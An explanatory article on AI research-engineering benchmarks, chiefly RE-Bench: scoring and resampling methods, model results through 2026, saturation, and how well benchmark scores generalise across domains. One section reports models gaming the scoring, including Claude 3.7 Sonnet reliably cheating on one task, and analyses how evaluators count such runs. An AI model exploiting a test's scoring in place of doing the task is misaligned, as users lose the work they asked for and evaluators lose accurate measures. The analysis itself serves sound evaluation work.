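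Fresh attempts help most when an agent tends to get stuck. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 on METR's wider collection of tasks. In 12 of them, the model kept repeating an action that had not worked, and a fresh attempt might have helped. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, so newer models may gain less from fresh attempts. Jurkovic guesses that best-of-k raises RE-Bench scores by the equivalent of four to eight months of progress.

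### Google DeepMind's procedure

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to help judge whether its models are close to automating AI research. For Gemini 3 Pro, it assumed a total budget of 32 hours, divided into 16 attempts of two hours each. It ran each task 24 times and estimated the best-of-16 result as follows:

1. Draw a sample of 16 runs from the 24.
2. Record the highest score in the sample.
3. Repeat this with many new samples.
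4. Use the spread of the recorded scores to calculate a 95% confidence interval.

This is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same data. It makes better use of the runs than a single set of 16 would, because the result doesn't depend on which 16 the evaluator picked. For the Scaling Law Experiment, Google DeepMind averages the scores instead of taking the highest, because the score is hidden.

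Still, 24 runs are not many for estimating a maximum. Bootstrapping usually allows a run to appear more than once in a sample, in which case about half of all samples of 16 include the best of the 24 runs, so one lucky run can greatly affect the result. Resampling also cannot produce a score higher than the best one observed. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts would fail all 24 runs about 8% of the time, and its best-of-16 success rate would then be estimated at zero instead of 81%.

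The 32-hour budget is four times the eight hours each person had. To equalize the time, one could take the best score from four people who each work for eight hours. Half the time, that score would be above the 84th percentile of individual human runs, which is somewhere between 0.66 and 1.22 on Lifland and Jurkovic's figures. Dividing the human time into two-hour attempts would be a poor use of it, since the median person has scored only 0.12 after two hours.

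Letting agents divide their time differently is reasonable if the aim is to measure what they can achieve. But an agent that scores 1 with 32 hours of attempts has not matched an expert hour for hour. Evaluators also use different time budgets. Lifland and Jurkovic base their projection on 16 hours per task, so their scores are not directly comparable with Google DeepMind's.

### What the design choices cost

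Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, but as Kwa and colleagues explain, a program can only grade solutions in a fixed format. This makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgments. An engineer at a company might reject a small gain in speed because it would leave colleagues with a script they cannot maintain, but that decision earns no credit on RE-Bench.

Visible scores help agents more than people. Professional forecasters consulted by Lifland and Jurkovic report that agents checked their scores about 25 or 37 times an hour, depending on the agent, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. The forecasters add that much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial parameters, which relies on frequent feedback. On METR's wider set of tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that models often struggled to judge their own solutions without clear feedback.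 Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every test of it was costly. RE-Bench scores may therefore overstate how well agents would do on research problems that give slower or less certain feedback.

The tasks also need little background knowledge. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that a top result involves changing about 250 lines of code, in files that total about 500. METR can therefore recruit outside experts and compare them with agents within a day, but the comparison leaves out the advantage people gain from knowing a project well. Kwa and colleagues measured that advantage on a few issues from their own code, and found that outside contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. One issue, which mainly required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. The RE-Bench baseline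 is thus closer to a capable newcomer's work than to an experienced team member's.

Small models and short training runs keep the tests affordable. In the Scaling Law Experiment, each trial run must use less than 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, a fiftieth of the number in the larger run the agent has to plan for. The RE-Bench environments in the study by Kwa and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on H100 chips (Nvidia GPUs for data centres), not counting the computing power needed to run the AI models. An outside organisation can afford tests on this scale, but the tests cannot show whether an agent's improvements would still work in a very large training run.

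RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and evaluators often use fewer. Google DeepMind leaves out Finetune GPT-2 for QA and Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest because both need internet access. Lifland and Jurkovic keep those two but leave out the Scaling Law Experiment and Restricted Architecture MLM, the latter because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The two versions share only three tasks, so readers need to know which version an average "RE-Bench score" comes from.

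With five tasks, a gain of one point on a single task raises the average by 0.2. More attempts at the same tasks give a more precise estimate of an agent's performance on them, but little information about how it would do on new tasks. Adding tasks would help, though each one needs a reference solution and several full days of expert work for the human baseline.

### Competitions and replications

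MLE-bench, a test suite for machine-learning work that OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives the data and instructions, trains a model and submits the model's predictions. A program grades them by the competition's own measure and compares the result with the original human leaderboard. The main score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal.

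MLE-bench has ten times as many tasks as RE-Bench, and it uses the results of many people without having to recruit them. The conditions were less controlled, since contestants chose their own tools and often worked for weeks. Many later discussed their solutions online, so leaked answers are a risk. The medal rate also has a fixed ceiling, because an agent gets no extra credit for far exceeding the gold-medal threshold. The competition organisers have already chosen the problem, prepared the data and decided how to measure success. An agent can do well by tuning and combining known methods for one dataset, without finding a method that works elsewhere.

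PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether an agent can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference. The agent must read a paper, write the code from scratch without using the original authors' code, and run the experiments. Each paper has a rubric, a detailed list of requirements that the paper's authors helped to write, because no single measurement can show whether a replication is faithful. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total. A language model checks which ones the agent has met, and the score is a weighted average.

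Replicating a paper requires understanding someone else's method and running a whole series of experiments, which RE-Bench tests only in part. PaperBench's weakness is that its scores depend on how accurately a model grades the replications. Scores are also capped at 100%, so an agent gets no credit for improving on the paper, whereas RE-Bench gives extra credit to an agent that beats the expert solution. PaperBench doesn't test whether an agent can choose a research question or invent a method, because the paper supplies both. RE-Bench leaves room for new methods, but METR chose the problem and the measure of success.

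## How have AI systems scored on RE-Bench, and is it saturated?

In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. This is above the human reference solutions' score of 1 but below 1.5, which some forecasters treat as saturation. On a pass/fail version of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its runs, while the next-best model passed 62%. RE-Bench was therefore not saturated in early 2026, although the pass/fail version left little room for higher scores.

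### Three published averages

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic put the best score at roughly 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, slightly below the median person's 0.66 after eight hours. Google DeepMind reports an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power for reasoning.

The gains were uneven across tasks. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks and scored roughly twice as high on the other two, the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also unusually strong on Optimize LLM Foundry, where its result corresponds to 1.60 on RE-Bench's logarithmic scale. Its average across all five tasks is 1.27, so the other four must average about 1.19, and it may still be below the reference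 solution on one or two of them.

All of these models are now old. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists several newer versions of Gemini Flash, as well as Gemini 4 Argon, a much larger step. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The best score a current model could get is probably above 1.27.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a broader "holistic assessment", which found that AI research has not sped up significantly from end to end and that humans remain involved even where AI has automated some parts. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report's list of capability thresholds that the model may be approaching, which covers cyberattacks, biological information and evading human oversight, but not AI research. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer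 has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Argon's model card lists both thresholds for AI research as "not reached".

We can't work out a RE-Bench score from these statements. The holistic assessment covers how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind, and a model could score far above 1.27 on short, well-defined tasks without automating much more of that research.

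### Why the averages do not form a series

It is tempting to draw a line through 0.6, 1.04 and 1.27, but the tests behind them differed.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Source | Lifland and Jurkovic | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Tasks left out | Scaling Law Experiment, Restricted Architecture MLM | Finetune GPT-2 for QA, Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Presumably the same two as for Gemini 3 Pro |
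| Time per task | Apparently 16 hours | 32 hours, as 16 attempts of two hours | Presumably the same as for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Set-up | Modular scaffold, best-of-k | Modular scaffold with minimal changes, best-of-16 on four tasks | Deep Think mode, otherwise presumably the same |

The choice of tasks could matter most. Suppose a model scores 1 on the three tasks that both versions share, 1.5 on the two that only Google DeepMind uses, and 0.5 on the two that only Lifland and Jurkovic use. It would average 1.2 in Google DeepMind's version and 0.8 in Lifland and Jurkovic's. That 0.4 difference is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of tasks may have favored Gemini 3 Pro, since the version used for Claude omits the Scaling Law Experiment, one of the two tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro improved most over its predecessors.

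The extra time probably matters less. If each attempt takes two hours, 16 hours allows eight attempts and 32 hours allows 16. For normally distributed scores, the best of 16 attempts is on average only about a third of a standard deviation higher than the best of eight. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between attempts, doubling the budget would add about 0.1 points.

The two Gemini scores are easier to compare, since Google DeepMind refers readers of the 3.1 Pro card to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of its tests. But the gain of 0.23 combines a new model with Deep Think mode, and we don't know how much each contributed. More computing power does not always help. In Google DeepMind's cyberattack tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it after adjusting for cost, and no better even at high levels of computing power. The card also gives no confidence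 interval for either average.

### The pass/fail results

Stanford AIMS Lab's table is a better way to compare models from different developers. It uses run logs that METR published for its time-horizon measurements. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.) The pass mark is presumably the one Kwa and colleagues used, the average human score after seven to nine hours.

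The table gives only the share of runs that each model passed, but the decimals help narrow down the number of runs. For example, the smallest number of runs that could give 97.44% is 39, with 38 passes. The last column below gives the smallest numbers of passes and runs that fit each share, assuming that the shares are simple proportions of all runs. The true numbers could be multiples of these.

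| Model | Share of runs passed | Smallest numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% | 38 of 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% | 28 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 19 of 42 |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 34 of 77 |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% | 13 of 34 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 35.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.0% | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0% | 1 of 4 |
| o3 | 19.3% | 11 of 57 |
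| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4% | 3 of 89 |

Gemini 3 Pro appears to do much worse in METR's results than in Google DeepMind's test, where it beat the reference solution on average. The two results are compatible because METR's figure counts every run, while Google DeepMind keeps the best of 16 on most tasks. If a model passed 35% of runs on every task, it would pass at least one run in 16 about 99.9% of the time. Even GPT-5.3-Codex, at 25%, would reach 99%. These estimates are too high if a model always passes some tasks and always fails others, because extra attempts would not help on the tasks it always fails.

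Lifland and Jurkovic treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the best model on RE-Bench in April 2025, yet it passed only 3 of 89 runs (3.4%), while the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, passed 7 of 76 (9.2%). The gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of cheating on one task may also have lowered its pass rate, if METR counted those runs as failures.

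### What explains the gaps between models?

Models with similar scores on other benchmarks are far apart on this version of RE-Bench. According to the comparison table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%. Their pass rates on RE-Bench were 97%, 35% and 35%, respectively. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were 72 percentage points apart on RE-Bench, though they were less than one point apart with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

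Chance can explain some of the smaller gaps, but not Opus 4.6's lead. Based on the run counts in the table, Opus 4.6 is about 4.6 standard errors ahead of Opus 4.5. This somewhat overstates the certainty because runs on the same task tend to have similar results, but equally able models would still be very unlikely to score 35 points apart. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex would be only about 1.2 standard errors if GPT-5.3-Codex had 40 runs.

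The pass mark exaggerates differences in ability. Suppose a model's scores on a task follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. If its average score rose by about 0.5, its pass rate could go from 25% to 97%. That improvement is substantial, similar to the difference between the median person's score after two hours and after eight, but much smaller than the change in pass rate makes it look.

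Some of the gap may also come from the scaffold. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the shared scaffold and 77.3% with OpenAI's own. If METR used a scaffold that suited Claude better, OpenAI's models could have lost a similar amount on RE-Bench. But the largest scaffold effect that Starace measured on GAIA was 28 points, which would explain less than half of the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

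OpenAI's results give another reason to suspect the test conditions. Its pass rate fell from 38% for GPT-5 to 35% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, and then to 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex, its score on Terminal-Bench with the shared scaffold rose from 54.0% to 64.7%. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become worse at research engineering while improving so much at related work. Random error, an unsuitable scaffold or a change in how the models approached the tasks all seem more likely.

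Anthropic's results look more like steady progress. Claude 4 Opus passed 19% of runs, Claude 4.1 Opus 28%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. A faulty test could produce one very high score but is less likely to produce this whole sequence. Opus 4.6's lead is therefore probably largely real, though its size is uncertain without matching scaffolds and a check of the winning runs.

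### Scores gained by exploiting the test

This check matters because models can sometimes raise their score without doing the task. METR reported in June 2025 that recent models had done this. RE-Bench is particularly vulnerable because agents can run the scoring function on most tasks and learn what raises the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated so reliably on Restricted Architecture MLM that, when Lifland and Jurkovic wrote, METR had not found a prompt that made it attempt the task honestly.

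Lifland and Jurkovic handled these runs by leaving out the whole task, which keeps false successes out of the average but also discards the results of models that did the task properly. Evaluators could instead count each exploiting run as a failure. This makes sense for measuring how often users would get the work they asked for, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task as intended.

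Google DeepMind did the opposite in a separate test of cyberattack skills, counting solutions that used unintended shortcuts as successes. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, two of them through such shortcuts. Experts who read the records of those two runs judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. Google DeepMind counted both to be cautious, which is reasonable in a safety test because underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it. The same rule could inflate a forecast of useful research work.

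How evaluators count runs that exploit the scoring can change a model's score considerably. If a model passes 30 of 40 runs but exploits the scoring in 10 of the 30, its pass rate is 75% with the exploits counted as successes, 50% with them counted as failures and 67% with those runs removed. The choice could also change which of two models ranks higher if one exploits the scoring more often than the other.

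Picking the best attempt makes the problem worse. If the 3 highest-scoring of 24 runs exploited the scoring, an evaluator who missed the exploits and took the best of 16 runs, sampled with replacement, would report a false score about 88% of the time. Google DeepMind keeps Restricted Architecture MLM among its five tasks, and the procedure it describes for RE-Bench has no separate step for removing such runs. A false score of 2 instead of an honest 0.5 on that task would raise the average by 0.3, more than the whole gain from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini models may not have cheated at all, but an average over so few tasks is reliable only if each winning run is checked carefully.

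### Is RE-Bench above human level?

Judged by average scores, RE-Bench is saturated. Gemini 3 Pro narrowly passed the reference solutions with 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed them clearly with 1.27. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also exceeds the 90th percentile of human runs, about 1.22, although the humans had eight hours and the model had 32.

Giving people the same total time probably wouldn't reverse the result, since the best of four eight-hour human runs would typically still score below 1.22. The comparison is rough because the human percentiles may cover a different mix of tasks, and it doesn't show that the model beats people on every task. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same comparison is too close to show whether the model or people would score higher.

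Passing human level is weak evidence that a benchmark is saturated, because two models can both score well above 1 and still be easy to tell apart.

### Has any model reached 1.5?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.23 below Lifland and Jurkovic's saturation mark and 0.23 above Gemini 3 Pro. Its score was about 76% of 1.67, the average of the estimated maximum scores from which they derived the mark.

They estimate that a score of 1.5 would beat about 95% of individual human runs and roughly match the best human's average across the tasks. Both can be true because a person's skill and luck vary from task to task. Someone might score 1.8 on one run and 1.2 on the next, so averaging 1.5 is harder than reaching it once.

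Whether a future model counts as reaching 1.5 could depend on which rules are used. Lifland and Jurkovic use five tasks they chose themselves and require the model to cost no more than a person. Metaculus' forecasting question *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) accepts any time budget from eight to 32 hours. A score of 1.5 in Google DeepMind's version would fit Metaculus' time limit, but it would not show that the model had reached 1.5 on Lifland and Jurkovic's tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro already scores 1.60 on Optimize LLM Foundry, so if its successors made no further gains on that task, they would need to average about 1.48 on the other four to reach 1.5 overall.

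### Can RE-Bench still separate the top models?

On RE-Bench's pass/fail results, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is about 0.03, far below the 0.7 that counts as high saturation. The index compares the best and fifth-best scores, which are 97.4% for Opus 4.6 and 38.2% for GPT-5. If the seven tasks are counted as the items, the standard error of the difference is 31 points, and R, the difference divided by its standard error, is 1.88. The index is low despite the small number of tasks because the two scores are so far apart.

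The index would change quickly if more models caught up with Opus 4.6. A best score of 100% and a fifth-best of 97% would put it at about 0.92, or very high. Current models may already have caught up, since the newest ones in the table date from around February 2026. A model better than Opus 4.6 could gain at most 2.6 points on the pass/fail scale, even if its programs ran much faster or its losses were much lower.

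The normalised scores leave more room for such a model. Two agents that pass every run could still score 1.3 and 1.6, and evaluators could rank them if they ran both on the same tasks with the same time budget and scaffold, and checked the best runs for cheating. The two Gemini averages come closest to such a comparison, but they cover a single developer and differ in reasoning mode, so they are not enough to show how well the normalised version separates the leading models from different companies.

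## Does a top score in one domain predict performance in others?

A model that sets a record in one domain usually beats older models in other domains too. The record is much weaker evidence of how well the model will perform in those domains, or of whether it will beat a rival released within a few months of it. Some people infer that a system that masters a hard domain must be generally capable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a system that can learn and reason as broadly as a person.

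### Does the test measure what its name claims?

A benchmark with a broad name, such as "language understanding", contains a particular set of tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability in the name. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tests built from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model can do well on the test and still fail on similar problems with larger numbers.

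Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability. Their two cases are GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and ImageNet. GLUE's designers collected 30 proposals from colleagues and, without a theory of language to guide them, chose among these partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. The result barely covered some basic skills, such as handling negation. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, of which 45% came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues think adding more tasks or pictures would not solve the problem. They recommend benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as error analysis, for broader questions.

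Their argument is convincing about what benchmarks contain, but it doesn't settle whether a score in one domain predicts performance in others. A vocabulary test covers very little of what a school teaches, yet pupils' results on it may still predict their marks in history. AI benchmarks may work the same way, but their designers seldom check. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 35.2% of the papers compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

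According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, such a comparison should check whether scores on two mathematics tests rise and fall together (convergent validity) and whether they are less closely tied to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

### The common factor in benchmark scores

An AI model's rank in one domain predicts its rank in another almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second test in the same domain. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. (The notes on method swap the last two figures, presumably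 by mistake.)

The true correlation between scores in different domains may be even stronger than the measured one. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes leaderboard scores as substantially noisy, and random noise in either score weakens the measured correlation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates how much of the difference between models a single number can capture. It uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation. This sum, called the first component, captures about half. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond among the benchmarks that count most. A model that does well on one of them therefore tends to do well on the others.

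Psychologists see this pattern in human test scores and call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that the term describes correlations between abilities and not simply their number. A system could have many skills and still lack general intelligence in this sense if improving one did not improve the others.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is much smaller than the first and only borderline significant. Models with a high value are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because Claude models have the five highest values. GPT-5 is among the five lowest. The remaining components look like noise.

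Epoch AI's handling of missing scores may have made the common factor look larger than it is. Many models had no score on many benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five closest matches in the data. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis was meant to find out.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay to improve each ability. The benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds until a developer concentrated on one domain. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game go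 and could do nothing else, is the extreme example of this concentration.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. By September 2026, however, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic may have trained its models harder on mathematics, or a general improvement in the models may have taken longer to improve their mathematics.

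### Correlation from shared growth

Newer models are better at most things than older ones. Any two scores that rise with the release date will be correlated, even if the abilities behind them have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a time trend, which is the same for both, and a part that is independent of the other benchmark. The correlation between the two scores is then

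correlation = T² / (T² + V²)

where T is the standard deviation of the trend across the models compared, and V is the standard deviation of the independent part. For models released over several years, T might be 20 points and V 10 points, which gives a correlation of 0.80. For models released within a few months of each other, T might be only 3 points, and the correlation drops to 0.08. One benchmark would then predict the other very well across generations and hardly at all among current rivals.

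Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The median of 0.73 therefore mostly reflects differences between generations of models, and it is a poor basis for choosing between two models released within a few months of each other.

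In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), it scored 59, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, but came first in only four of the nine evaluations. It trailed Opus 5.5 in programming and Meta's Muse Wonder in knowledge work, although Muse Wonder scored nine points lower on the full index.

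If developers keep improving their models in every domain at once, a record in mathematics will still help predict gains elsewhere, whatever causes the shared growth. If the contingent explanation is closer to the truth, Epoch AI expects this to last only as long as investment funds progress in each domain.

### Time horizons in different domains

Percentage scores are hard to compare between domains because each benchmark's designers decide how difficult its tasks are. Time horizons, usually given for a 50% success rate, offer a common scale because they measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans. The main figures in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR also found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the absolute horizons differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks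 to range over several orders of magnitude.

Similar growth from different starting points would explain why scores in different domains correlate so well even though the level in one is a poor guide to the level in another. Epoch AI gives an example from OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded on about 73% of the tasks, and the best systems at the time on a little over 40%. Those systems' horizon for this kind of work was therefore probably under two minutes, though newer models may have improved. Yet those older systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read, so the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

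Model performance also varies within a single domain. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Knowing a task's field and length is not enough to reliably predict whether GPT-5 will complete it.

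In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

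The likely reason is that judgement is harder to grade automatically, and so harder to train. If so, record scores in mathematics and programming partly reflect how easy the answers are to check, and we should expect less progress wherever success is slow or difficult to confirm. However, two tasks are a small sample, and the assessment of the evaluations depends on the opinions of METR's own staff.

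### The ARC-AGI series

Epoch AI suggests testing the deep explanation with a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose answers have not leaked. But outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for it. The ARC-AGI series, created by the researcher François Chollet, is a long-running attempt at such a test. Its puzzles are meant to be new to every system and to need almost no background knowledge, so that a high score reflects learning on the spot.

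| Version | What the system has to do | How fast scores rose |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | Low for years, then a sharp rise after a technical breakthrough |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder puzzles | Winning competition score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and win in few moves | GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9% within six months, depending on the scaffold |

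ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as tests of passive fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems presented in full. ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions, so the system must explore the game by taking actions, build a model of its rules, decide what the goal is, and plan how to reach it.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, Fields Model, scored 91.25% and that all the winning systems can run offline. Teams build their entries to solve ARC puzzles, so a high score is no reason to expect that the same program can write software or review a contract. A score on a test of novelty is evidence of general ability only if the developer did not prepare the system for that kind of test.

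General-purpose models avoid part of this objection, and their results on ARC-AGI-3 at first seemed to show that a top score in one domain doesn't predict performance in others. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and scored 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary people can solve. OpenAI admits in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the low scores puzzled it.

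OpenAI traced part of the gap to the scaffold. One of its two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold, Sol solved all six levels. Some of the apparent lack of ability was therefore a loss of memory between moves. But if the starting score was 7.8%, tripling it gives about 23%, still far below Sol's score in mathematics.

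### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The scaffold made an even larger difference for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
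|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score varies by 45 points with the amount of reasoning when it uses the Standard harness, but by about 3 points with the Provider Adapter. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scores higher with the adapter than it does at any setting with the Standard harness. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

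TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's result came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score is still eight times Sol's, so Astra is much better at these games, whichever harness one prefers.

How people will use Astra determines which of its scores is the better guide to other domains. The adapter is closer to a product that manages the model's memory. The Standard harness tests how well Astra selects what to write down on its own, a skill it may need on long jobs without such help. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it now publishes both results.

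Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

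ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, whereas real situations are more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize does count the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation. This seems fair, though its analysis does not address whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. If it did, the result would be less impressive.

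### Astra on professional work

Two months after Astra's success, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 11 professional domains, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering. The best model scored just 12%. According to a breakdown in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9%. Astra, which had near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, came third with 9.6%.

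The low totals alone do not show that Astra's abilities are narrow, since designers of new benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail. Safety filters also lowered the scores of Astra and Opus 5.5 in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (work on making AI systems behave as intended). Astra ranks first without those three domains, so its lead in other tests partly carried over, although its high scores did not.

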